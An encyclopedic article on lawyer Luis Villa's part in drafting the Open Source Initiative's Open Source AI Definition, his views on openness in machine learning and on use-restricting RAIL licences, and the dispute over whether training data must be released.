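# Luis Villa and the Open Source AI Definition

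## How the definition was made and Villa's part in it

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a set of conditions for calling an artificial intelligence system open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit founded in 1998, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, after more than two years of research and consultation. Luis Villa, an American lawyer and former programmer, took part in the early rounds. He was an OSI director from 2012 to 2015, and since 2022 he has written about what "open" should mean for machine learning.

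Villa got involved in open source in the late 1990s, while studying political science and computer science at Duke University. He maintained an operating system for Lego robots and then worked at Ximian, a startup that built software for GNOME, a free desktop for Linux. After law school he joined Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where he led the revision of the Mozilla Public License, one of the standard open source licences. On his site, lu.is, he also lists work for Google in its litigation with Oracle, and jobs at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, as deputy general counsel and then head of community engagement. According to his author profile, *Luis Villa*, he chaired the OSI's licensing committee while on its board.

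By the time the OSI turned to AI, Villa was general counsel of Tidelift, which he had co-founded. Tidelift takes money from corporate customers and pays it to the maintainers of the open source packages those customers depend on, often one or two people per project. Sonar, a code quality and security company, has since bought Tidelift, and Villa is now Sonar's VP Legal for Product and Policy. He also sits on the board of Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes the best-known licences for sharing texts and images. It announced his appointment on 5 July 2023, during the events described below.

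### Why a licence on the code is not enough

The OSI's standing comes from the Open Source Definition (OSD), a list of criteria it has maintained since 1998. It publicly reviews software licences against the list and approves those that pass. To pass, a licence must essentially grant what the free software movement calls the four freedoms: to use a program, study it, modify it and share it. The OSD prohibits field-of-use restrictions, which are terms that forbid using the program for particular purposes, such as medical or military ones. The program must also come with its source code in the form a programmer would choose to work from when changing it, which lawyers call the "preferred form for modification". A compiled program, the string of machine instructions that a computer runs, does not meet this condition because hardly anyone can edit it.

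With ordinary software, a programmer needs only the source code and permission to change it. Machine learning systems have more parts. Engineers write code that defines the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), cleans the training data, and runs the training. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that largely determine how the model behaves. Other code, called inference code, runs the finished model. A company could release all of this code under a licence that the OSI approved long ago but keep the parameters to itself, and the public would not have a working model.

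Which of these parts is the preferred form for modification depends on the change one wants to make. A hospital that wants a language model to handle its own paperwork can fine-tune it, or train it a little further on a small, specialised dataset. For that it needs the parameters but not the original training data. A researcher who wants to know how the model would behave if it had never seen certain texts needs the training data, the code and enough computing power to retrain it from scratch. In MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means* (2024), Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director at the time, gave a similar list of possible ingredients and admitted that the mechanics of exercising the four freedoms on such a system were "not clear".

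There is also a legal difficulty. Open source licences rely on copyright, through which the owner permits copying on certain conditions. At a panel the OSI held in 2022, one of the lawyers pointed out that some parts of a machine learning system may carry no copyright at all, in which case a licence has no copyright to rely on. Permission to study the training data is also of little use to someone who never receives the data.

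The Open Source Initiative (OSI) concluded in 2022 that it could not simply translate the Open Source Definition (OSD) for AI. In its later report on the process, it described its top objective as working out what the OSD's source code clause means for an AI system. Most of the disputes of the next two years stemmed from that clause.

### Panels and a deadline

The first stage was a public inquiry called *Deep Dive: AI*. The OSI recorded podcast interviews and then, in October 2022, held four online panels on business, society, law and academia. Villa sat on the society panel on 13 October with Kat Walsh of Creative Commons, Kit Walsh of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In the OSI's transcript, *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, Maffulli introduces Villa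 as a "developer turned attorney" who had helped draft quite a few open source licences. "Too many open source licenses," Villa replied. The panel spent at least as much time on regulation and liability as on licensing, and Villa spoke on all three.

He was also pursuing the subject outside the OSI. In *Recap*, a post for Tidelift's blog, Bixby (2022) mentioned a session at a Linux Foundation meeting on 10 November where Villa and Justin Colannino, a Microsoft lawyer, were to discuss whether machine learning models were the new open source projects. Colannino was on the OSI's board by the following summer.

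Early in 2023 the OSI proposed a timetable to its partners in which drafting would fill 2024 and end in 2025. It had in mind a process like the drafting of version 3 of the GNU General Public License, the free software movement's main licence, which went through a long public consultation before its release in 2007. Villa knew that process first-hand. In TWiT's *FLOSS Weekly 756 Transcript* (2023), Simon Phipps, a co-host of the podcast, recalled bumping into him there. By the OSI's account, the partners unanimously thought the timetable was too slow, because companies were already using "open source AI" as they pleased and the phrase was losing its meaning by the week. The partners also feared that European Union regulators would write their own definition without consulting the people who build open software.

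Both worries were plausible. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source in July 2023, although the licence restricted how people could use it. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, exempts certain open source projects from some of its stricter duties, so a company that could stretch the term might gain lighter regulation as well as goodwill.

The OSI's board set October 2024 as the deadline for the definition and required it to have the support of people who develop, deploy or use AI systems, or are affected by their decisions. The definition also had to come with real examples of systems that meet it, so that it would be based on current practice.

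### The San Francisco meeting

The first drafting meeting took place in June 2023, for four hours one afternoon at Mozilla's offices in San Francisco. The group was small and included many lawyers. Open Source Initiative's *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) lists eight participants from outside the OSI: Villa, Lila Bailey, Adam Bouhenguel, Gabriele Columbro, Heather Meeker, Daniel Nazer, Jacob Rogers and Derek Slater. It notes that they did not represent their employers. Maffulli attended for the OSI with board members Pamela Chestek, Aeva Black and Colannino. The group's task was to set ground rules and begin a working document.

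The participants generally agreed that the Open Source Definition, by then 25 years old, did not cover AI and that reusing its exact terms would not solve the problem. Most also wanted to keep its ban on field-of-use restrictions. Several sympathised with developers who wanted to prevent harmful uses, but the consensus was that a licence is the wrong tool for this. One participant cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence ruled out medical applications. Researchers had found ways to reconstruct mental imagery and to communicate with people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. This participant understood the licence to bar the researchers from using the model to help such patients, and they did not have the millions of dollars needed to train their own.

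The group showed little support for requiring attribution, or crediting authors, for training data. The data has so many contributors that there is no single author to credit, and one member imagined that crediting them all would take a PDF of 300 million pages.

The OSI called the group "soundly divided" on transparency of training data. Some of the disagreement came from differences between kinds of data, such as postcodes and a single patient's tumour scans. One person objected that when a private company trains a model in private, the public has "no idea what is forming or shaping those models". Another worried that people might withhold their medical or financial records from training and so leave the models biased. Making all training data public would address the first concern, but it would also make it harder to get people to contribute such records. The participants also noted that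 the law would not always let developers publish what a definition would ideally require. They settled none of this, and data remained the most contentious subject to the end.

The OSI published remarks from the meeting without the speakers' names. Villa attended, but no argument from that afternoon can be credited to him, and it is unknown which side he took on the training data question.

### Workshops and webinars

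In September 2023 the OSI ran 18 webinars with 37 speakers. Villa took part in one of them, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, with Daniel McDuff, Danish Contractor and Jenny Lee. A RAIL, or Responsible AI License, lets others use a model but forbids listed uses, and Contractor was one of its creators. The webinar reopened a question on which most of the San Francisco group had already made up their minds, and its panel included an advocate of use restrictions.

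The OSI launched the public drafting process in October 2023 at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. It had hired a firm, Do Big Good, to run the process using co-design, a method in which the people affected by a decision help make it. Participants in workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa reworded the four freedoms for AI, one at a time. In the resulting text, for instance, the freedom to modify covers changing a system "for any purpose, including to change its output". The OSI did not ask participants to make their names public, so its records do not show who attended.

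As a guest on *FLOSS Weekly* on 1 November 2023, Villa urged listeners to join the OSI and praised its policy work, adding, "No longer a board member, no conflict of interest here." Six weeks later the OSI held another workshop session at AI.dev, a conference in California. Villa was also on the conference programme, with a separate talk that Tidelift advertised as an account of the shortcomings of open licensing in machine learning.

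### The drafting year

Some people who wanted to contribute had complained that in-person meetings shut them out, and in 2024 the OSI moved most of the work online. Four working groups, with 32 named members in total, each examined one system: Meta's Llama 2, the language models BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a computer vision library. They voted on which components a developer must release. The OSI worked the results into version 0.0.6 of its draft, published on 10 March. In May, volunteers started checking 13 systems against that version and the two that followed. Maffulli held 21 public town halls between January and October. Training data was still in dispute that autumn, and on 10 and 11 October the OSI brought 18 people to Paris for a workshop on that subject alone.

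The OSI counted more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries. It estimated that 31% of them developed open source AI, 46% deployed it and 90% were end users; one person could belong to several groups. Over 30% were women, transgender or nonbinary people, and over 40% were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Do Big Good deliberately sought this diversity, approaching organisations in sub-Saharan Africa and elsewhere, because technical experts and activists from rich countries had made most of the earlier decisions about open source. The board's scheme also had a category for people who write or edit licences, which would include a lawyer like Villa, but the OSI did not estimate their share.

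The Open Source Initiative (OSI) said on its page about the process that the final text needed endorsement from at least five representatives of each of six groups: system creators, licence creators, regulators, licensees, end users and people affected by AI. After its board approved the text, the OSI released version 1.0 at All Things Open in Raleigh, a year after the launch at the same conference.

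Some companies told the OSI that the process moved too fast for them to get an official position approved internally, even when their employees had volunteered. Other critics called the process undemocratic and the selection of volunteers biased. In its own review, the OSI admitted that the rapid pace had at times hindered consensus, and it recommended a longer timeline for any future effort. It had wanted a similar timeline in early 2023, but its partners talked it out of the idea.

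Villa had agreed with the partners that a definition was urgent. In March 2024 he told MIT Technology Review that the open source community needed to settle on a single standard quickly, or someone else would "fill that vacuum." He did not envy the OSI, which had more time and less scrutiny when it wrote its software definition. The magazine identified several interviewees as participants in the OSI's process, but it introduced Villa only as Tidelift's cofounder and legal lead.

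The OSI's records for 2024 fit that description. Villa is not among the working group members, the system reviewers, the guests at the Paris workshop or the 13 individuals who endorsed version 1.0 at its launch. In April 2026 his name was still missing from the OSI's longer list, titled *Endorser organizations*. He may have followed the drafting more closely than this suggests, since anyone could join the town halls or post in the OSI's forum. The lack of an endorsement does not show that he opposed the text. His documented part in the process consists of the panel in October 2022, the meeting in June 2023 and the webinar that September.

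## What Villa thinks "open" should mean for machine learning

Villa set out his general view in an essay for his newsletter on openness and machine learning. He drafted the essay before January 2023 and added a passage about power that month. He calls "open" a shortcut, one word that covers a mix of values, rules and techniques. He says it helps people with slightly different values work together on a project, but causes trouble when they discover that their definitions don't quite match.

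Villa expected machine learning to bring in a crowd of newcomers who would redefine "open" for themselves, and he did not want to waste his "short life arguing over rigid rules". In *Open(ish) ML*, the slides for an online talk dated 7 November 2022, he used his own term, "open(ish)", for work that is inspired by traditional open source but does not, or does not yet, follow its rules. On one slide, he answered the question of whether machine learning is open with "I don't care." He wrote that the technology is so different that the word "open" can obscure as much as it illuminates, and that open source people already meant several things by it.

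The OSD protects use for any purpose, but many AI practitioners reject the freedom to run a program for racist or sexist purposes. Villa says in the essay that these practitioners have so much influence in the field that the open movement must at least offer them strong counter-arguments, though he does not say they are right.

### Four values and a question about power

Villa judges a project by four values: easy entry, governance, legibility and ethical outcomes. Easy entry means that interested people can turn up and contribute something worthwhile. Governance means that people outside the inner circle have some say, even if only the right to fork the project (copy it and take it in another direction). Legibility is how well outsiders, including governments and the people the software affects, can understand it. Villa is undecided about ethical outcomes. He is open to licences that enforce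 them, but he also finds it plausible that corporate open source does more good than harm, even if it sometimes helps bad actors.

Villa does not include licences in this list. He treats them as one technique for passing on a community's norms, and writes that the movement was wrong to fixate on licensing as the "One True Technique". He also counts repair and improvement as a technique, and calls it a nice-to-have "for the moment". Most software is already too complex for individuals to fix, and he expects machine learning to be worse. The OSD requires source code so that people can modify programs. If modification is only nice to have, people who argue for releasing training data have to rely more on legibility.

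Villa wrote the passage on power after a friend asked him what machine learning does to power in the industry and he realised that his draft never used the word. He now holds that any discussion of openness is incomplete if it leaves out power. He writes that many people came to open source because it challenged the dominant companies, and were surprised when it often strengthened them. In November 2023 he told TWiT's podcast *FLOSS Weekly* that Facebook called its models open, though not in a sense open source people would recognise. The company could "sort of get away with that" because it had the hardware to train good models. Early open source developers had depended on commercial Unix systems until Linux freed them. He said AI might also become cheap, but that it might not.

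Villa prefers "legibility" to "transparency" because he thinks people confuse making something available to read with whether anyone can read it, or does. A company can publish a model's billions of parameters, but nobody can read them. As an example, the podcast's host, Doc Searls, said he had asked several image generators for a plain AM radio tower, and they kept covering it with dishes and other equipment. Villa explained that the internet probably has many more pictures of the other kinds of tower. Anyone can examine the numbers in an open model, he said, but someone who doesn't know about the different kinds of tower would never think to look for that bias.

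He thinks illegibility also occurs outside machine learning. At the OSI's panel in October 2022, he pointed out that Google had for a long time not known exactly how it arrived at its search results. He also mentioned Toyota, whose vehicle software only certain expert witnesses could inspect during lawsuits over unintended acceleration.

### Why training is not compiling

Villa writes in his slides that data and models are not code, and that training is "definitely not compiling". A lawyer who knows software will probably think of a model as a kind of compiled program, because training turns data into a model much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. Villa starts with this comparison and then drops it.

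A programmer can change one line of source code, recompile at almost no cost and usually predict the result, while changing the training data means retraining the model. Collaboration also differs, because a program can start small and grow as strangers add to it, but a model needs all its data at once. Villa counts Wikipedia as a small dataset and 3 terabytes as a moderate one, and gives 240 terabytes for a leading openish image collection. For a long time he largely ignored machine learning because these demands seemed to rule out easy entry.

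He therefore replaced "is it open?" with "is what open?", and asked this separately about the training framework, the model and the data. Developers often use open source frameworks. For the data, he wrote only "Complicated!" Legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) have since taken up the same approach, arguing that openness in AI is not all or nothing and that the law should support more precise combinations of open components.

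Villa also wrote in the slides that the model is not the preferred form for modification, "so…?", a remark that bears directly on the OSD. The training data is an obvious candidate for that form, but he did not draw that conclusion. A year later, on the podcast, he called models "opaque blobs" that are in some ways easier to modify than traditional source code. Both remarks can be true, since fine-tuning a model is much easier than finding out why it behaves as it does, but they suggest different answers to whether a developer must release the data.

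### Training data as a supply chain

Villa wrote about training data at more length in KDnuggets' *AI and Open Source Software*, an undated article written, judging by its contents, in late 2023. He compares datasets with open source libraries. Software companies built products on hundreds of thousands of free libraries because they could. This turned volunteers into suppliers, which surprised many of them. He calls this an accidental supply chain and thinks machine learning developers are about to repeat the mistake with thousands of public datasets. Each dataset can bring legal, maintenance and security problems. For example, attackers were able to poison collections of training images because the collections often drew on defunct web domains.

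His remedy is to keep records, so that developers can trace how they built a model and how their choices, including their choice of data, affect what it does. He mentions model cards, which are standard descriptions of a model and its limits, and machine-readable lists of ingredients, which two software standards were extending to AI. He considered model cards still weak in practice, and expected this work to take years and perhaps need government intervention.

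In the article, Villa never asks developers to release the data. The OSI later took a similar position by requiring data information instead, but his article is about managing a supply chain, not about who may use the words "open source". Parts of his thinking would support a stricter rule. He wants developers to trace, among other things, how each source affects the model, and a list of sources does not show this by itself. Tidelift, announcing a talk he gave in December 2023, also described datasets as the "source" for open AI. Developers would have to release datasets if they were source code in the OSD's sense, but Tidelift's quotation marks suggest a looser comparison. Its main point was that the people who create datasets resemble the software maintainers it pays.

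Some of Villa's other remarks weigh against a strict rule. A single open source licence more or less works worldwide because almost every country belongs to the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty. Data has no such common base. Villa told the 2022 panel that the United States, the EU, Japan and Mexico all license data differently, even before considering privacy and liability. He had no good ideas for writing global rules given these differences, which troubled him.

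He was also wary of requiring permission to train on other people's work. He said on the podcast that open source succeeded partly by reducing friction, and that software had benefited from fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He had defended that doctrine for Google against Oracle. He may also have had a business interest in requiring permission, because Tidelift was exploring whether there was a market for its maintainers' code as training material. His statements up to 2023 do not settle whether a developer who documents the data but withholds it may call the model open.

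### The trouble with RAIL licences

Villa was much more definite about licences that restrict use. Anyone who passes on a model under a RAIL licence must impose at least the same restrictions on the next user, according to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. Villa reviewed the RAIL licences in autumn 2022, in a post that Sonar now hosts. Stable Diffusion and BLOOM both used them. He thought RAIL might be the most important licence of the next three to five years, however well or badly it was drafted, because lawyers would have to deal with software that popular.

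Villa's most basic doubt is whether copyright covers a trained model, which is closer to data than to creative expression. If someone accused him of breaking a model's licence, he writes, his first defence would probably be that he didn't need one. Even a valid licence would bind people unequally. In an open source project like Linux, nobody can rewrite all the code, so large companies must respect the licence like everyone else. But a company with enough computing power can retrain a model and ignore the old terms.

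The clause Villa finds in some ways the most radical lets the developer update the model remotely and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Many companies would object to this more than to any ethical duty, because it gives an outsider control over their running systems. The licence also has no rule for what happens if a user adds a feature and the next update deliberately blocks it.

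The prohibited uses are in an appendix that each project can rewrite. Villa thinks this makes some sense and might lead to faster improvement, but his first reaction is that it will cause conflicts, since someone who chains two models together may have to obey two different lists. The lists are also very short for what they cover. Criminal and product liability laws run to hundreds of pages, and courts have added thousands more of interpretation. In his slides, he described the appendix as an attempt to "jam" criminal law, tort law and human rights law into one page.

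He also asks who would obey the bans. The ban on giving medical advice would probably have some effect, because hospitals and device makers have large compliance teams, but the ban on harassment would have almost none, because serial harassers don't read licence agreements. Villa suggests leaving criminals to the criminal law. For companies, the drafters might require transparency instead of forbidding particular acts, so that regulators can see what the companies are doing and respond.

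Villa calls the lack of a patent grant in the RAIL licence for source code "deeply problematic" in a field where companies are filing patents quickly. He also says that the duty of licensees to make their own users comply is hard to write in an enforceable way, and that volunteers will need better protection from claims if the EU makes developers liable for AI. In his view, none of this should stop a company from using a RAIL-licensed model, but it should make the company hesitate. He concludes that the licences do not meet the OSD but are still open "in several colloquial senses", because they encourage collaboration and let most people use and change the tools.

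At the September 2023 webinar, the drafters of RAIL said they conceived it because they worried that companies were releasing AI without proper ethical consideration, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary. One inspiration was the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. The drafters wanted the AI community to regulate itself and establish norms. They thought openness does not address the harm that negligent or malicious users can do. The summary also includes a counter-proposal to keep "open source" undiluted and call restricted models "responsible source". The OSI does not name the speaker behind each view, so none can be attributed to Villa.

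Muñoz Ferrandis, one of the drafters, had already conceded at the 2022 panel that no licence could control everyone downstream. He said that deterring some misuse was still a gain, and that developers treat a licence as a social institution and don't much care whether copyright backs it. GitLab (2023), which makes software development tools, noted that Villa and another lawyer, Kyle Mitchell, found some of the terms too vague to comply with, but it still valued RAIL as a signal that ethics matter.

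This only partly answers Villa. Vagueness does little harm in a statement of norms, but a RAIL licence is also a legal document, and vague terms cause the most difficulty for people who take them seriously. Villa made this point about another ethical licence in 2020, arguing that a company willing to take risks will exploit an ambiguity, while a conscientious nonprofit will try to respect the spirit of the text and may find the licence harder to use.

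### Is he really open to ethical licences?

The licence Villa was discussing in 2020 was the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights. The software library vcr, which Tidelift used, had just switched to it. In Sonar's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use* (2020), Villa said he personally sympathised with the licence's goals but had asked his team to stay "for now" on the older version of vcr, which had an ordinary open source licence.

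His reasons resemble those he later gave about RAIL. The Hippocratic License allowed a program's author to end a company's licence on the basis of any allegation, even the author's own, which made the author "judge, jury, and executioner". It also required companies to obey the law. If the Linux kernel adopted such a term, an online software company could lose its right to run Linux over a small, accidental breach of labour law for which the government would have imposed only a reasonable fine.

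Villa applied the same standards to both licences, so his criticism of RAIL does not contradict his stated tolerance. He never objected to either for having a moral aim. The standards are hard to meet, because any short text about harm will be vague and no copyright licence will stop a criminal. In Computer Weekly's *Open source licence series* (2019) he had reported a near-consensus among open source lawyers that licensing is at best a poor tool for promoting ethical beliefs. His own suggestions point towards a much narrower licence than the RAIL drafters wanted, one aimed at large companies that would require disclosure and have someone other than the licensor judge accusations.

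### Layers beyond licensing

Villa was dissatisfied with licences but did not give them up. Mitchell (2019), in *Heather Meeker Ethos*, compared licensing with other ways of pursuing social goals and borrowed Villa's answer: "Why not both?"

At the 2022 panel, Villa said that model cards were probably much more important than licences in machine learning, and credited the point to Muñoz Ferrandis. A licence can only set guardrails, while a model card helps people decide whether a model suits their purpose. He compared this to jury selection. He had just been called for jury duty, and the court had spent two weeks choosing jurors, much of it asking about their biases, because nobody can second-guess the verdict afterwards. He also took some of the blame for programmers' habit of using a copyright licence whenever they want to control how others use their work. He said in the Open Source Initiative's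 transcript that open source lawyers had encouraged this habit for years and were now running into its limits.

He also accepted regulation, even if it reduced openness. When Muñoz Ferrandis predicted technical standards of 200 to 250 pages, Villa replied that this was "sort of the end of open". He added that this might not be a bad thing, since perhaps open development could not produce AI that was trustworthy enough. He thought people would look back on the era of unregulated software as naive. Kit Walsh doubted that there had been such an era, since she regularly dealt with people who could not publish their software because of export controls or copyright law.

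By December 2023 Villa was calling the combined approach "defense in depth", a cybersecurity term for using several protections so that the failure of one is not fatal. The approach suited the existing business of Tidelift, which listed five layers in its announcement of his talk: the creators of datasets, intellectual property rights and licences, the workers who assemble the data, the industry that builds on the models, and governments. The announcement did not explain how the layers would work together, but Villa's comments on RAIL suggest that companies would answer to licences and regulators, and harassers to the criminal law.

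### Rewriting the Open Source Definition

Villa could also write strict rules. He redrafted the Open Source Definition (OSD) in 2020, then revised the style in 2021 because bad drafting increasingly frustrated him. He called the result version 1.99 and published it as *Refactoring OSD*. Refactoring a program means reorganising its code without changing what it does, and he tried to do the same with the definition.

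The existing OSD mixes up the question of whether a piece of software is open source with the question of whether a licence is. Villa traces the confusion to Debian, a Linux distribution whose guidelines the OSI adopted. Debian distributes software, so it had to answer both questions at once. His draft separates them. Software qualifies if it comes with an open source licence and with its source code in the preferred form for modification. For licences, he lists the permissions they must grant, the restrictions they must not contain and the conditions they may impose. He wanted to make the OSD easier to understand and the OSI's licence reviews more reliable. He also thought a clearer text would be easier to build on if the OSI ever chose to change the definition.

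The draft keeps the ban on field-of-use restrictions, so RAIL licences would fail it as well. This is weak evidence of what Villa would prefer, since he was trying to preserve the OSD's meaning and said he was not endorsing any proposal to change it. His separation of software from licences is more useful for AI, because the rules about licences could apply to a model with little change, while the OSI had so much trouble with the rule about source code.

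The redraft and the essay also serve different purposes. An organisation that approves licences needs rules that give the same answer each time, while a writer deciding which projects deserve attention can weigh values and change his mind.

### Applying the four values to an open-weights model

Mistral 7B is a language model from the French company Mistral. A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, used it as an example of shallow openness because the company can release the parameters under the OSI-approved Apache 2.0 licence while keeping the training data and code to itself. The discussion below uses the model to illustrate Villa's four values and does not represent his verdict on it.

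Mistral 7B does fairly well on easy entry. Anyone with modest hardware can download it, fine-tune it and share the result, although outsiders can't help build the original. On governance, the licence gives everyone the right to fork the model, which might meet Villa's minimum. The right is limited, because someone who forks the model can adjust the existing parameters but can't retrain it from the same data, and outsiders get no say in the company's next model.

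The model is weakest on legibility, because outsiders can test what it does but cannot check how it was trained. Its ethical outcomes depend on how people use it, and the licence does not forbid any use. Villa also asks about power. Users do not have to pay for access through a company's servers, but they still depend on a company with enough hardware to train the next model.

That makes Mistral 7B open(ish), more so for people who want to build with it than for those who want to understand it. Villa sets no minimum score and does not rank the four values, so someone who cares most about legibility could reasonably reject the model. Releasing the data would help researchers with the time and equipment to study it, but most other people would find a few terabytes of text about as hard to read as the parameters.

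## Must the training data be released?

Mistral's 7B model does not qualify as open source AI under version 1.0 of the definition, because Mistral released the parameters without the training code or an adequate description of the data. Mistral could meet the definition by supplying both, without releasing the data itself. Participants at the first drafting meeting in June 2023 already disagreed about whether to allow this.

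The Open Source Initiative lists three things a developer must provide. The first is data information, which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must say where all the training data came from, what it covers, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, even if nobody can share the data. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

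The definition also requires the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, under OSI-approved licences, and the parameters, under OSI-approved "terms". The OSI avoided the word "licence" for the parameters because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers them. The same rules apply to a company that releases only weights and wants to call them open source.

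The OSI divides training data into four classes:

| Class | What the developer owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The data itself | A collection of permissively licensed texts |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to find it | Satellite images that people may download but not redistribute |
| Obtainable: anyone can get it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it | Posts licensed from Reddit |
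| Unshareable: privacy or other law prevents sharing | A detailed description | Patients' medical records |

These classes come from the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, not from the definition. In the answers, the OSI says developers must share open data, but the definition only requires them to list publicly available data and where to find it. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a group for open source offices in companies and public bodies, summarised the requirement in its slides as a list of the data plus "the actual dataset, when allowed", which is closer to the answers than to the definition.

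### The OSI's case for a description

The OSI's argument starts from how people change models. Programmers write and read the Linux kernel's source code, and can reliably rebuild the same program from it. A model acquires its behaviour during training, often unpredictably, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process. Villa had made a similar point, writing that training is not compiling. The OSI accepts that data is important for studying a model, but says practitioners do not necessarily use it to modify one they have already trained.

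The law can also prevent developers from releasing training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained its Pythia models on a public text collection called the Pile, which its host took down after a copyright complaint. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* pointed out that sharing the Pile still appeared to be legal in Japan. If the definition required data to be released, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and a model might lose the label whenever its dataset disappeared. Some developers have no dataset to release because they use federated learning, in which the data stays on many separate devices.

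The OSI also argued that requiring the release of all training data would limit open source AI to models trained only on open data. It expected this niche to be tiny, even compared with open source's niche in ordinary software, while proprietary developers kept training on everything else. A participant in *Training data access*, a thread on the OSI's forum, thought such a rule would leave few open source models beyond toys and research projects.

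*Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, by Felix Reda, sets out the legal argument in detail. Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, directs developer policy at GitHub, a code-hosting company. Open source licensing assumes that whoever publishes a program has the right to pass on everything in it. AI developers usually don't have that right over their training data. The EU, Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that let developers copy works for training, but the EU's exceptions do not let them publish the copies.

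In the EU, a developer can legally train on web pages whose owners reserve all rights but have not opted out of AI training. The developer can't legally republish those pages, but can disclose which version of each page it used and how it fetched and prepared the text. Someone else can lawfully collect the same pages and train an equivalent model. Reda argues that if the definition required developers to release the dataset, only proprietary developers would benefit from the copyright exceptions that allow such training.

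Using only public domain works does not solve the problem, because the public domain differs between countries. The first version of Mickey Mouse is in the public domain in the United States but still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. Copying only has to be legal where it takes place, but a dataset posted online has to be legal everywhere people can download it.

Reda acknowledges that his argument depends on a description good enough for someone to collect the data again. That condition is hard to meet because web pages change and disappear.

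### The case for the data itself

In her forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, julia ferraioli, an AI strategist on Amazon Web Services' open source team, compares an AI system to a program with many dependencies, which is open source only if every necessary component is. She thinks a definition that starts from the law will be brittle, because the law differs between countries and keeps changing. Her colleague Tom Callaway argued that if good open datasets are scarce, people should put time and money into making them instead of lowering the standard.

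Bruce Perens, who created the original Open Source Definition (OSD), believes that the training data is the source code and that the OSD already covers it. Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, quotes his fear that someone will now write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the rights that companies find troublesome, and that each company might eventually have its own. This is only a prediction, but companies in other fields that want to withhold something could also use the OSI's argument that a strict rule would leave too few qualifying products.

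The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which maintains the original four freedoms, wants the software, the raw training data and the processing scripts to grant those freedoms. In slides for a February 2025 talk, the FSF specified that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch as well as train it further. It still held this position in April 2026, when it listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their computing, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

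### What people need in order to modify a model

Fine-tuning can change a model a good deal without the original training data. A Mozilla developer wanted to remove human annotators' biases from a model that describes images, and fine-tuning it on about 30,000 captions revised to be gender-neutral was enough. The developer then tested thousands of images by hand, including some meant to make the model fail, and found no gendered descriptions.

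Other changes are much harder to make afterwards. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological weapons. It was far harder to teach these models the missing material than to teach it to models with safeguards added after training. Someone who has only the finished parameters can't repeat this experiment.

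The data also matters for studying models. If a researcher changes both the training method and the data and gets a better model, they can't tell whether the method helped. Outsiders can't audit data they don't have. A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* cited researchers who had searched open training collections and found material from language model benchmarks. A model trained on such a collection may score well partly because the test material was in its training data.

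In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a Debian developer of about 25 years suggested that a work can have more than one preferred form for modification. For example, one person may want to edit a piece of music as a score and another as a recording. The developer could not afford to retrain Mistral 7B and so preferred to have the parameters. But Debian also asks whether the original author has an advantage because of something other people lack. A company that keeps its training data to itself plainly has one, at least over anyone who wants to retrain the model.

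Villa returned to the subject in February 2025, after a conversation at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels, about the preferred form for modification. In *freedoms-for-who, revisited briefly* (2025), he called the four freedoms "extremely developer-focused" and wrote that AI was making it more obvious that different users value openness for different reasons.

The OSI's own rules weaken its argument from fine-tuning. They require the full training code so that others can fork the system, including by training a new version on different data. People who only adjust the finished parameters may not need all of that code, but anyone who does also needs data to run it on. The OSI therefore has to show that a description of the training data is an adequate substitute for the data itself.

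### The comparison with Quake III

Ordinary software has a precedent for free code with non-free data. In 2005 id Software released the source code of its shooting game *Quake III Arena* under the GNU General Public License, but kept the rights to the maps, textures and sounds. Programmers accept the game's engine as open source, even though people still have to buy the original game to play it.

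But id Software's programmers did not derive the engine from the maps. Anyone can read, change and recompile the engine without the maps, and volunteers have used it with their own artwork to build a free game, OpenArena. A model's parameters do come from its training data, and replacing the data means training another model. The inference code is the nearest equivalent of the engine, because it can run different sets of parameters. The precedent is a good reason to call that code open source, but not to call the parameters open source.

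### Can anyone rebuild a model from a description?

An earlier draft of the definition required enough information for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". Maffulli explained in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that the wording was "vague on purpose" so that it would still apply as technology changed. ferraioli answered that it was so vague as to be nearly meaningless, because people would disagree about who is skilled, what is equivalent and which data is similar.

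Version 1.0 is more specific about what to disclose, but it does not specify how close counts as "substantially equivalent". Small omissions can matter. If a developer published the address of every Wikipedia article used in training, ferraioli would still want to know when the developer fetched them, since the articles change.

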